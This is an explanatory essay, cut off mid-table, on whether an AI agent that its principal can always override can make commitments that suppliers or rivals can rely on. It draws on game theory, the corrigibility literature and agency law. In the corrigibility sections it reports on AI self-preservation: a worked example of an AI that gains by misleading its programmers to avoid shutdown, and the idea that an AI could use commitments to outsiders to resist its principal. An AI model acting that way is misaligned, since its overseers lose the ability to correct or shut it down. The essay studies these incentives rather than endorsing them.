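# Can an AI that its principal can always override make binding commitments to others?

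## What makes a promise believable, and what makes an AI correctable

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for someone else with little step-by-step direction. It can look for suppliers, negotiate a price and place an order, and a state could use one in talks with another state. The AI's principal is the person, company or state that it acts for and that may give it orders. A third party is anyone else who receives the AI's promise, such as a supplier or a rival firm. The principal normally keeps an override, which is the power to stop, redirect, retrain or replace the AI regardless of what it has promised.

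Many AI safety researchers want principals to keep the power to override AI systems, and want those systems not to resist. Third parties have a game-theoretic reason to dislike this power, because a party that is free to break its promises has trouble getting anyone to rely on them.

### An order that nobody fills

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing AI orders custom parts. The supplier must first spend 40 on tooling that is useless for any other customer. If the manufacturer honours the order, each side ends up 30 better off. Once the tooling exists, though, the manufacturer can override its AI and cancel, perhaps to take the finished design to a cheaper factory. The manufacturer then gains 70 and the supplier loses its 40.

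| What happens | Buyer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier declines the order | 0 | 0 |
| Supplier tools up, buyer honours the order | 30 | 30 |
| Supplier tools up, buyer overrides the AI | 70 | −40 |

We can predict the outcome by working backwards from the last decision. Once the tooling exists, the buyer gets 70 by cancelling and 30 by completing the deal, so it cancels. The supplier can foresee this before spending anything. It would lose 40 by accepting the order and get 0 by declining, so it declines. Both sides get 0, although a deal worth 30 to each was available.

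The buyer is worse off because it can cancel. If it couldn't, the supplier would be choosing between 30 and 0, so it would start tooling and the buyer would collect 30. The option to cancel looked worth 70 to the buyer but has cost it 30. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this kind of reversal. An honest AI doesn't solve the problem. It may report the buyer's present intentions accurately and work on the order until it is told to stop, but the supplier's loss depends on what the buyer will want on the day the tooling is finished.

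The example leaves out repeat business, reputation and any court that could penalise cancelling. It also assumes the supplier is certain of the outcome, which a real supplier would not be. If *p* is the supplier's probability that the buyer will honour the order, tooling up is worth 30*p* − 40(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

### Credible and binding

Commitment devices can raise *p*. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term for mechanisms that can enforce commitments, such as escrow payments (a neutral party holds the money until the goods arrive), assurance contracts (pledges that take effect only when enough other people pledge) and ordinary legal contracts. The unfilled order is a small example of the inability to commit credibly, which the paper describes as a key reason why rational actors sometimes miss cooperative outcomes.

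*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. A swindler's promise meets this definition if people believe it. Under a more useful definition, a commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect that the promisor will carry it out.

"Binding" describes the promisor's options and has two senses. In the strict sense, the promisor cannot break the commitment. In the weaker sense, the promisor can break it, but only by incurring a penalty fixed in advance. A promise can be credible without being binding. If cancelling had been worth 20 to the buyer instead of 70, the supplier could have relied on the order without a contract. A buyer could also bind itself without becoming credible, by locking its AI's software so that nobody can cancel. It would gain nothing, because the supplier has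 no way to inspect the lock.

A party can sometimes commit itself without anyone's help. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists moving first, sinking costs and destroying one's own options as ways to do this. It contrasts these unilateral commitments with multilateral ones, which parties make by contract under a legal framework or, increasingly, through software that executes the terms. The supplier's tooling is a sunk cost, but it commits the supplier, who now has 40 at stake in the deal, and leaves the buyer, whose commitment is needed, as free as before.

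Whatever makes promises believable also makes threats believable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the example of two drivers in a standoff, each waiting for the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car forces the other to give way. AI assistants that are good at making commitments may therefore benefit their principals at other people's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to commit "dual-use" because it supports treaties and contracts but also enables extortion and brinkmanship. An override weakens both uses. If the car's owner can still steer it remotely, the other driver has much less reason to swerve.

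Whether the AI has promised to do something or not to do something also matters. Suppose the purchasing AI promises to pay on delivery and to keep the supplier's design confidential. The buyer can stop the payment by switching the AI off before delivery. This would not break the promise of confidentiality, since a system that is off discloses nothing. To break that promise, the buyer has to redirect the AI or obtain the design some other way. *Multi-Agent Risks* mentions an AI that credibly commits to erasing any private information it receives. After the AI has erased the information, a later override cannot make the AI disclose it.

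### What "correctable" means

The usual technical word for a correctable AI is "corrigible". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply it to an AI that cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite the incentives that a rational agent has by default to resist. They list four minimum requirements:

- The AI tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
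- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The definition lets the creators decide what counts as a correction, so it contains no test to distinguish repairing a fault from cancelling an order for profit. The fourth requirement also bars a corrigible AI from protecting the supplier's order by handing it to a new agent that nobody can stop.

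By default, an AI has an incentive to resist being switched off, because it usually does worse at its goal if that happens. Soares and colleagues model this in three steps. The AI acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. If nobody presses the button, the AI scores points for its ordinary task. If somebody does, it scores points for shutting down. It is hard to choose how large the reward for shutting down should be.

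Suppose that filling the order scores 30, shutting down on command scores *c*, and the chance of a press is one half. The AI can also mislead its programmers, which takes effort that lowers its score for filling the order by 2 points but cuts the chance of a press to one quarter. Its expected score is ½ · 30 + ½ · *c* if it leaves them alone and ¾ · 28 + ¼ · *c* if it misleads them, so misleading them scores higher whenever *c* is below 24. If the AI can instead raise the chance of a press to three quarters with the same effort, it does better by provoking its own shutdown whenever *c* is above 32. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form. In their simplest case, making the two rewards equal (*c* = 30 here) removes both incentives, but they knew of no solution that met all their requirements.

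An AI that was rewarded for filled orders, and resisted cancellation for that reason, might be a very reliable trading partner for the supplier. But the definition of corrigibility rules out such an AI.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, extends these results to a wider class of agents. One of his theorems implies that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. He calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to. This is a narrower requirement than corrigibility, because a shutdownable agent need not repair the button or accept changes to its design. A principal who can only shut the AI down could stop the payment in the example but could not make the AI break its promise of confidentiality. Thornley also mentions promises and threats among the ways an advanced agent might prevent its own shutdown, so an AI that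 can commit to outsiders has one more way to resist its principal.

Christiano (2017), in a post also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word more broadly. He wants AI systems that help people find and correct the AI's mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, make better decisions, and acquire resources and "remain in effective control of them". The last aim matters for promises because a buyer whose AI has irrevocably committed the buyer's money no longer controls that money. Christiano's AI would turn off because it acts on its overseer's current preferences and the overseer wants it off, not because its rewards are balanced. He expects this to be fairly robust, since even an AI with an imperfect picture of those preferences can predict that people want the off button to work.

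Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that training an AI to satisfy people's local preferences would make it corrigible. In *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"), Harms (2024) proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal, because any other top-level goal, even a benevolent one, gives the AI some reason to resist correction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) lists five characteristics of a purely corrigible model. It works to increase its principal's ability to understand and control it, accepts shutdown or new goals unconditionally, makes its reasoning and possible flaws plain, asks for guidance before irreversible or ambiguous steps, and has no drive to protect its objectives beyond staying corrigible.

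In one of their proposed experiments, the principal gives the model detailed instructions for dealing with third parties, then gives new orders that conflict with them. The researchers check whether the model follows the new orders. A model that passes would drop the parts order with the supplier if the principal asked. Under this design, a promise to an outsider holds only until the principal changes the instruction behind it.

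It is uncertain how far anyone can build such a system. Harms has since added a note to his 2024 summary saying that his attempt to formalise corrigibility "failed catastrophically", and linked to a longer self-criticism from November 2025. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal, neither training runs nor benchmarks. The essay *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, by some of the people who first proposed corrigibility, argues that solving hard problems largely means getting around obstacles, that a programmer's restrictions are obstacles too, and that AI companies are unlikely to train in a corrigibility that survives the transition to superintelligence.

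### Why keep the override

The main argument for keeping the override is that an AI may have faults nobody has found yet. Soares and colleagues write that the more complex an AI's goals become, the less likely programmers are to specify them perfectly on the first try. A faulty system also has the most reason to resist repair. The AI developer Anthropic makes a similar argument for human oversight in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave. It says that training is far from perfect and that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without being aware of it. Anthropic asks for less than Potham and Harms do. It wants Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight, but says this does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic.

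The same document shows that more than one party may have the power to override an AI. Anthropic counts itself, the businesses that build on its models, and end users as Claude's principals, and it has its own oversight most directly in mind. A supplier dealing with a purchasing AI built on a commercial model therefore has to consider the developer as well as the buyer, because the developer might retrain or withdraw the model for reasons unrelated to the order.

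Thornley adds a different reason for a shutdown button. People's wants may change, and the button lets them retire an agent that serves their old wants and build one that serves the new ones. This benefits the principal, but it is also the danger the supplier faces, because a buyer that cancels for an extra 40 has also changed what it wants.

Advocates of corrigibility concede that the power to correct an AI can be abused. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows formally that corrigibility and net human benefit are logically independent, so an AI can respond perfectly to human intervention and still produce bad outcomes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that people could use the power to update an AI's goal for "limited private interests", and recommends care in deciding who may make updates and which updates they may make, possibly through voluntary commitments,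 regulation or oversight bodies. The buyer's cancellation is a commercial example of such abuse. The AI had no fault to correct, and the buyer used the channel meant for correcting faults to break a promise because doing so was profitable.

A commenter under Christiano's post argued that if people can override any binding commitment an AI makes, no AI can trust another AI more than it trusts that AI's user. A reply in the same thread proposed asking separately whether people can delegate to an AI and whether they can use AI to bind themselves.

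There are five answers to whether an AI can stay correctable and still make a promise the supplier can rely on when spending 40 on tooling. The most sceptical is that it cannot, because while the override exists, the AI's promise is only a forecast of what the buyer will want later. The second, which follows the reply in that thread, is that the promise binds the buyer and the AI merely carries it out. The third is that the AI can make limited commitments, which are small or short enough to be safe, or can be broken at a known price. The fourth keeps the override but moves it from the buyer's sole control to all the parties jointly or to an outside body such as a court. The fifth is that an AI should not be able to bind its principal at all, because this protects the principal from a faulty or manipulated AI and protects everyone else from threats that nobody can call off.

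## The case that an AI open to override cannot bind anyone

### Rules one makes for oneself

The sceptical answer rests on an old point about self-imposed rules. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) argued that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of the state, because the sovereign can repeal any law that proves troublesome. Hobbes concluded that the sovereign is free even before the repeal, since anyone who "can be free when he will" is free already. He thought that no one can be bound to himself, because whoever can bind can also release, and so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound".

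When the manufacturer in the parts example tells its purchasing AI to see an order through, it makes a rule for its own software. The supplier may know about the rule but has no say in it. By Hobbes's reasoning, the manufacturer is free to cancel the order from the moment it gives the instruction. A long record of orders the AI has completed is then evidence only that the manufacturer has not yet wanted to cancel one.

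The word "onely" matters because a promise to somebody else is ordinarily different from a rule for oneself. The person who is owed the promise decides whether to give it up. If only the supplier could release the manufacturer, Hobbes's argument would not apply. The sceptic claims that an AI's promise looks like a promise to the supplier but works like a rule the manufacturer sets for itself, since the manufacturer can cancel it alone.

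### Schelling on having no way out

If a party that can release itself is not bound, it may gain by losing that power. One of Schelling's examples in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Refusing to go higher won't convince the seller, who can guess that the buyer would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him with a loss. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, the seller has to accept. The bet is useless if the buyer and the third person can secretly cancel it.

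The standoff between two drivers, which game theorists call chicken, shows the same effect in numbers. Each cell lists the first driver's payoff, then the second driver's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Once the first driver has thrown away the steering wheel, only the bottom row remains. The second driver would lose 1 by swerving or 10 by going straight, so they swerve, and the first driver gets 1.

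Throwing away the wheel does not commit the first car to going straight if an owner with the same payoffs as its driver can still steer it remotely. If the second driver goes straight, the owner loses 10 by doing nothing and 1 by steering away, so the owner steers away. The second driver can work this out and goes straight, which leaves the first car's side with −1.

An override does less damage to this threat if the owner might not use it. Suppose the second driver believes the owner will steer away with probability *q*. Going straight is then worth *q* − 10(1 − *q*), which is better than −1 only if *q* is above 9/11, or about 82%. The threat therefore works if the second driver sees more than about an 18% chance that the owner will let the cars crash. The supplier in the parts example had to be at least 57% confident that the buyer would honour the order. These figures depend on invented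 payoffs, but they suggest that an unreliable override could ruin ordinary promises while leaving threats of disaster fairly effective.

Schelling also described two ways an agent can help its principal commit when bargaining. The principal can give the agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, provided the other side can see that they are hard to change. Or the principal can use an agent with its own interests. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

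A correctable AI can't fill the first role because its principal can change its instructions at any time, although a computer program with fixed instructions could follow them more exactly than any human envoy. It is no better in the second role if it resembles the model that Potham and Harms propose, which has no drive to protect any objective beyond staying corrigible. Such an AI would comply if its principal wanted to break a deal, whereas a human negotiator may object, stall or resign.

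### What delegation has to look like to work

Economists have since worked out when hiring an agent, or signing a contract with an outsider, changes what a rival does. Their results compare Nash equilibria with subgame perfect equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, each party's plan is the best reply to the other's. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each plan must also be the best choice at every point where the party might have to act, even points the game never reaches. This stricter test rules out empty threats and promises. A contract has commitment value if it can produce an outcome that would fail the stricter test without the contract.

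In one example, a firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself. A rival decides whether to enter, and the incumbent then sets a normal or a low price.

| Rival | Incumbent's price | Rival's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters | Normal | 10 | 10 |
| Enters | Low | −10 | 0 |
| Stays out | Normal | 0 | 30 |
| Stays out | Low | 0 | 15 |

The incumbent wants to keep a rival out by threatening to charge a low price. But once the rival has entered, a low price earns the incumbent 0 and a normal price earns it 10. The threat is not credible, so the rival enters and each firm earns 10.

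Suppose the incumbent first signs a contract with a backer, such as a bank, that wants to earn at least 5. The incumbent pays the backer 5 if it charges the normal price, and the backer pays the incumbent 6 if it charges the low price. If the rival enters, the incumbent gets 6 from the low price and 5 from the normal one, so it would carry out the threat. If the rival stays out, the incumbent gets 25 from the normal price and 21 from the low one, so it charges the normal price. The rival would lose 10 by entering, so it stays out, and the incumbent earns 25 instead of 10.

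This example has the same structure as a bargaining game in Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (2009). Whether the contract deters the rival depends on who can see it and who can change it.

**Visible contracts that nobody can change.** The rival stays out if it can read the contract and knows that the contract is final. Gerratana and Koçkesen credit Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) and later papers with "folk theorems" for some classes of delegation games under these two conditions. A folk theorem is a proof that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The same literature covers agents who play the game themselves, such as a manager who decides how much a firm produces. The firm's owner can gain an advantage over competitors through the manager's pay contract.

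**Secret contracts.** A principal could describe a tough contract to its rival and privately sign a softer one, so the rival has little reason to believe what it hears. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts add nothing to the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems of managing an agent and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

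Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they fail, a clause the principal included for another reason, such as sharing risk, may commit the agent as a side effect. The developer of a commercial AI model might likewise have trained it, for reasons unrelated to the parts order, to refuse certain instructions. The buyer may then be unable to use the model to break certain promises, though the developer could still retrain it.

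Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found more scope for secret contracts in games where one side moves after the other and outsiders can see whether the principal has hired an agent. In their example, the first player proposes how to divide some money. A low offer gives the first player $5 and the second player $1, and a high offer reverses these amounts. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A second player without an agent would accept $1, so the first player makes the low offer.

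Suppose the second player can hire an agent under a secret contract. A tough contract rewards the agent for refusing low offers and accepting high ones, while a soft contract rewards it for accepting anything. A high offer gives the first player a guaranteed $1. A low offer gives the first player $5 if the agent is soft and nothing if it is tough, so the high offer is better whenever the chance of a tough agent is above 80%. Koçkesen and Ok argue that the first player should take the hiring itself as a signal that the agent is tough, because nobody would pay for a soft agent who brings in only the $1 that was available anyway.

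This reasoning holds only if the agent's sole use is strategic. Koçkesen and Ok assume that the agent just makes decisions, knows no more than the principal and costs less than the advantage it brings. Companies use AI agents mainly to save time and labour, so a supplier dealing with one learns very little about whether it has tough instructions. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the principal and agent do not renegotiate the contract once the game begins.

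**Contracts that the parties can renegotiate.** Suppose the rival enters despite the contract between the incumbent and its backer, and the backer sees this. If they keep to the contract, the incumbent cuts its price and gets 6, which the backer has to pay. If they cancel it and the incumbent charges the normal price, the incumbent gets 10 and the backer loses nothing, so both prefer to cancel. The rival can foresee this, so the contract does not deter it from entering.

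Gerratana and Koçkesen show that, in general, when a contract can cover everything that might happen and the parties can renegotiate it without friction, it can support only the subgame perfect outcomes that were possible without it. This is true whether or not outsiders can see the contract, and it is the strongest theoretical support for the sceptical answer.

They also show that one realistic friction can save the contract. Suppose the backer can see the incumbent's price but not whether the rival has entered. After entry, the incumbent offers to charge the normal price if the backer will accept 3 instead of 5. Accepting helps the backer if the rival has entered, because the backer would otherwise pay out 6, but hurts it if the rival has stayed out, because it would otherwise collect 5. An incumbent with no rival would also rather pay 3 than 5, so the backer can't infer entry from the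 offer. A backer that expects no entry therefore refuses, which gives the incumbent a reason to cut its price, so the rival does better by staying out.

The rescue is limited. The rival cannot see the contract in this version, so there is also an equilibrium in which it expects a harmless contract and enters. The proofs cover two-move games in which the contract's payments depend only on the second move. Such a contract also cannot support every plan. In this example, the normal price is worth 10 more to the incumbent than the low price if the rival enters, and 15 more if it stays out. A reward between 10 and 15 for cutting the price therefore makes the incumbent cut it only after entry, but no single reward could make it cut the price only when the rival stays out.

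Sometimes the backer's ignorance doesn't help. Gerratana and Koçkesen show this with a second game, retold here as a choice of technical standards. Two firms choose a standard, one after the other, and both get nothing if their choices differ. The second firm gets 20 if both choose B and 10 if both choose A, while the first firm prefers A. The second firm signs a contract that makes it choose B whatever the first firm does, and pays its backer a fee of 5.

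If the first firm chooses A anyway, the second firm can offer its backer 8 to be released from the contract. The backer was going to get 5 in every case, so it can accept without knowing what the first firm chose. In the entry game, the backer had to know what had happened before it could judge the offer. The second firm ends up with 2 instead of −5. The first firm can predict this, so it chooses A.

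Other frictions can also hinder renegotiation. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe an entry model by Dewatripont (1988) in which an incumbent signs a contract with a labour union. A rival sees the contract and decides whether to enter, and the union may then propose new terms. By then the incumbent has private information that affects its payoff, and the contract can still deter entry. In a model by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993), the contracting parties cannot transfer utility to each other, so one may be unable to compensate the other for agreeing to a change.

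### An override needs nobody's agreement

None of these papers models an AI, and most of their agents are people or firms that want money. The sceptical case is stronger in one respect when the agent is a correctable AI. Renegotiation requires two parties to agree, and in the entry game the incumbent remains committed because its backer refuses to renegotiate. An override needs only the principal's decision, and a fully corrigible AI accepts it without compensation.

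The friction that protected the contract is also likely to disappear. Gerratana and Koçkesen apply their results not only to backers but also to agents who see the rival's move and ask for new terms, when the principal cannot check whether they are telling the truth. A human sales manager might invent a competitor to get an easier target. A correctable AI is supposed to report honestly, keep its principal informed and have no private stake in easier terms. Its principal can believe its report that the rival has entered and then change the AI's instructions, so the features that make the AI safe for its principal to use also make it useless as a commitment device.

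The sceptic still needs to assume that overriding is easy in practice. A principal may be asleep, may not be following the negotiation, or may need several departments to agree. If a rival knows this, an AI that can be overridden in principle may deter it as much as one with fixed instructions. The theory therefore supports the conclusion that a power to change the instructions destroys their commitment value when the principal can use it promptly, knows what has happened and loses nothing by using it. If one of these conditions fails, the instructions may keep some commitment value.

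### No more trustworthy than its user

A common hope is that advanced AI systems could make agreements that people cannot. People find it hard to prove their intentions to one another, but AI systems might be more transparent, since one system could perhaps inspect another's code or training. A commenter on Christiano's *Corrigibility* worried that corrigibility would cancel this advantage, arguing that no AI can trust another AI more than it trusts that AI's user.

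Let *u* be the chance that the user will let a promise stand, and *r* the chance that the AI will keep it if the user does not interfere. The chance that the other side gets what it was promised is *u* × *r*, which can never be higher than *u*. Suppose a supplier thinks there is a 50% chance that the manufacturer will let the parts order stand. A purchasing AI that keeps its word 90% of the time gives the supplier a 45% chance of being paid. An AI that always keeps its word raises this to 50%, still below the 57% that the supplier needs before it spends money on tooling.

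Better inspection doesn't raise the limit. An AI that examines the purchasing AI closely will find that it is honest, competent and willing to cancel the order if told to, but won't learn what the manufacturer will want next month. Inspection may even reduce trust, if the other side had assumed that the purchasing AI would refuse to cancel.

The limit is more serious for agreements that need many participants. If ten companies sign a pact through their AIs, and each company independently has a 90% chance of letting its AI comply, the chance that all ten comply is about 35%, even if the AIs themselves are perfectly reliable.

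Deals between correctable AIs can be worthwhile despite this argument. The supplier should accept the order if it thinks there is a 95% chance that the manufacturer will let it stand, and a reliable AI helps because it adds few failures of its own. But the argument shows that AI would not create a new kind of trust between parties that do not already trust each other. Rival states and competing AI companies, which have the most to gain from better commitments, are in this position.

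The reply that proposed separating commitment from delegation still accepted much of this argument. An AI that enforces an agreement between two parties could not be corrigible by either, which the reply called a big reason why such a "treaty AI" seems "a bit scary". The same would be true of an AI that one party builds to honour a treaty whatever that party later wants.

### A promise as an old order

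The argument so far rests on the assumption that a correctable AI obeys a newer order over an older one. Suppose the manufacturer tells its AI on Monday to place the parts order and see it through, then on Thursday tells it to cancel. The supplier relied on Monday's instruction, so it would like that instruction to take priority.

It is hard to say why Thursday's order should take priority. Harms lists the priority of the present over the past as an open question in the series of posts that sets out his proposal. One possible reason is that the manufacturer often knows more on Thursday than it did on Monday. But people also forget things, and a correctable AI should not ignore its principal because the principal has forgotten last month's reasons. If greater knowledge were the reason, the AI could also refuse Thursday's order because the manufacturer will know still more next week.

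A better reason is that an order correcting a mistake has to come after the mistake. An AI that always gave priority to its first order could never be corrected, and one that gave every order equal weight would be nearly as hard to correct. A manufacturer that had confirmed an instruction every day for a year would have to countermand it every day for another year to change the AI's behaviour. For an AI to remain correctable, later orders must eventually prevail over earlier ones that conflict with them.

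"Eventually" allows some delay, though correctability doesn't fix exactly how much. Every system takes some time to respond, and an AI whose new orders took effect after an hour would still be correctable in most settings, while one that took a century would not. The supplier might be satisfied with a fairly short delay if it covered the time between tooling up and being paid. But a longer delay, which would protect the supplier for longer, would also leave any fault in the AI uncorrected for longer.

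Hobbes had a similar view of old laws. *Of Common-Wealth* describes a conqueror who governs a defeated people by their former laws. Those laws now belong to the conqueror, because the legislator is the person whose authority keeps them in force, whoever first made them. A custom likewise has legal force only while the sovereign's silence means consent. An instruction to a correctable AI has the same kind of authority. The AI still follows Monday's order on Wednesday because the manufacturer has left it in place. The promise to the supplier adds nothing to that authority, because it is just an old order that an outsider has heard about.

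The manufacturer might try to solve the problem by also telling the AI on Monday to complete the parts order even if it is later told to stop. If the manufacturer then orders it to cancel on Thursday, the AI has to break one of the two instructions. If it cancels, the extra instruction gave the supplier no assurance. If it refuses, it is resisting its principal's current attempt to correct it, and the principal's earlier request doesn't restore the principal's control. The manufacturer may have given Monday's instruction by mistake, or because a faulty AI advised it to. A designer can choose either behaviour, but cannot have an AI that is fully correctable on Thursday and also immune to Thursday's order.

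### The argument in premises

The sceptical case can now be set out in six premises.

1. The principal will sometimes gain by breaking a promise that its AI has made.
2. A correctable AI obeys its principal's latest order, even if doing so breaks the promise.
3. The principal can give that order without anyone else's consent.
4. Giving the order costs the principal less than it gains by breaking the promise.
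5. The principal has time to give the order before the AI has done what it promised.
6. The third party knows all of this.

The third party should therefore expect the principal to break the promise whenever it would gain by doing so. The AI's word adds nothing to the third party's trust in the principal, and a third party without that trust should refuse the deal, as the supplier did.

The first premise allows for exceptions, since a promise is believable without any commitment device if the principal never gains by breaking it. The sixth premise matters because a third party who does not know that the principal can override the AI may rely on a worthless promise.

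Three of the four rival positions reject one of the remaining premises. Those who would share the override or move it to an outside body deny premise 3, since the principal could then no longer cancel alone. Supporters of limited commitments deny premise 5 when they let an AI complete a small transaction too quickly for anyone to intervene, and premise 4 when they attach a penalty to breaking the promise. Some also deny premise 2 during the transaction. Those who regard the inability to bind as a protection can accept all six premises and disagree only with the assumption that the conclusion is bad news.

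The view that the commitment binds the principal instead of the AI denies premise 4 and leaves the AI fully correctable. The manufacturer can still tell its AI to cancel, and the AI will obey, but the manufacturer then owes the supplier damages. This view also explains why the sceptical argument would seem strange if applied to human employees. A company can tell its purchasing manager to cancel an order too, and suppliers accept orders from purchasing managers every day. They rely much more on the company's liability than on the manager's willingness to defy the company.

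## The case that the principal is bound and the AI only carries out the promise

### Commit first, delegate afterwards

Suppliers who count on a company's liability rely on the distinction, drawn in the reply under Christiano's post, between making binding agreements and delegating work to an AI. If a mechanism of any kind can bind a person to a promise, that person can hand the work to a fully correctable AI, because the mechanism holds the person to the promise and the AI doesn't have to.

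In the parts example, the mechanism could be a contract. When someone breaks a contract, common-law courts usually award the other side enough money to put it where performance would have left it. If the manufacturer cancels, the supplier loses 40 instead of gaining 30, so the manufacturer owes it 70. Cancelling is then worth 0 to the manufacturer, while honouring the order is still worth 30. The manufacturer therefore lets the order stand, and the supplier can start tooling. If the AI develops a fault halfway through, the manufacturer can switch it off and have an employee finish the purchase without breaking any promise.

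The supplier doesn't have to be sure of winning. If *e* is the chance that it sues successfully and collects the money, cancelling is worth 70 − 70*e* to the manufacturer, which is less than 30 whenever *e* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

The argument is valid, but its first step assumes that something, such as courts or reputation, already holds the principal to its word. If so, a correctable AI adds no new obstacle, just as a company's promise is no weaker for being sent by email. Otherwise, the argument fails before any AI is involved. The reply therefore doesn't support the commenter's hope that AI systems might make agreements their users could not.

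The two problems are also a little harder to separate than the reply suggests, because an organisation's staff help keep it to its promises. A manufacturer that wants to leak a supplier's design needs an employee to do it, and the employee may refuse or warn the supplier. If a correctable AI takes over that job, the contract is the same but the manufacturer has one fewer obstacle to breaking it.

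### The right to be sued

Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Schelling (1980), in the later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, argues that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money or doing business with anyone it might harm. Liability looks like a burden once a lawsuit arrives, but the other party would not have made the deal without it.

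The right to be sued also answers Hobbes's objection, because the manufacturer cannot release itself from a promise that the supplier can enforce.

An AI has no such power of its own. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that AI agents cannot pay fines or damages or appear in court. Schelling gives the example of a contractor who may be unable to strike a bargain because he has no assets to pay damages and the law does not imprison debtors. An AI is always in that contractor's position. If its order has any legal force, it is because the law treats the order as the manufacturer's.

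### How an AI's order becomes the company's

Agency law governs people who act for other people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main US rules, which judges developed case by case. It defines an agent as a "person" who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A purchasing AI is under its principal's control, but it is not a person. Kleinberger (2011) concludes in a textbook that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary.

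Recent scholars mostly accept this and borrow from agency law without applying it directly. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) draws principles from it for designing and regulating such systems. Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) uses it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and draws on software engineering for ways to meet them.

The supplier still has a contract, because legislators dealt with ordering software decades ago. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Act treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it. Minnesota's version (Minnesota Statutes, *Automated Transactions*) allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Ordinary contract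 law then determines the terms.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, has produced similar rules for international trade. Under Article 12 of the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications in contracts, a contract formed by automated systems is not invalid merely because no human reviewed each step. UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting goes further by setting out how to attribute a system's actions to a party. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the Model Law attributes the action to whoever uses the system for that purpose. A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

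These rules defeat the objection that no human agreed to the order. They don't settle whether this AI was allowed to place this order.

### What survives an override

Actual authority is one of two kinds of authority that the Restatement distinguishes. An agent has it when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to it, that the principal wants it to act. Even the agent is often unsure whether it has this authority. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platform the AI may use, what deals it may enter or whom it may sell to, and a third party can't see the instruction.

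Apparent authority protects people in that position. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and can trace this belief to something the principal did. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she may make agreements for the bar. Her word alone would not meet the Restatement's test, but the owner made her the manager, and distributors normally expect managers to buy drinks. If these rules apply to AI by analogy, a supplier dealing with a manufacturer's purchasing AI should not rely on the AI's claim that it can spend up to a certain sum. The supplier should look for evidence from the manufacturer, such as a notice on its purchasing site or a series of earlier orders that it paid for.

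A company that has never given the AI apparent authority may still be liable if it carelessly lets a third party believe that a deal is on the company's account, and the third party justifiably makes a "detrimental change in position" as a result. Spending 40 on useless tooling would be such a change.

An override ends actual authority but not necessarily apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. The Ninth Circuit (2017), a US federal appeals court, applied this rule to a client whose lawyer had offered to settle a lawsuit. The client had emailed the lawyer asking him not to dismiss the case until they had talked. The judges did not decide whether the email withdrew the lawyer's authority to settle. The other side could accept the offer because it had no reason to think he had lost that authority. California's Civil Code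 (FindLaw, as of January 2026) has a similar rule. With some exceptions, a good-faith deal with an agent binds the principal if the other party did not actually know that the principal had revoked the agent's power.

For the parts order, everything depends on when the manufacturer withdraws the AI's authority and whether the supplier knows.

| When the manufacturer withdraws authority | Likely result |
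|---|---|
| Before the AI orders, and the supplier knows | No contract |
| Before the AI orders, but the supplier does not know and the order still goes out | Contract, if the supplier's belief is reasonable |
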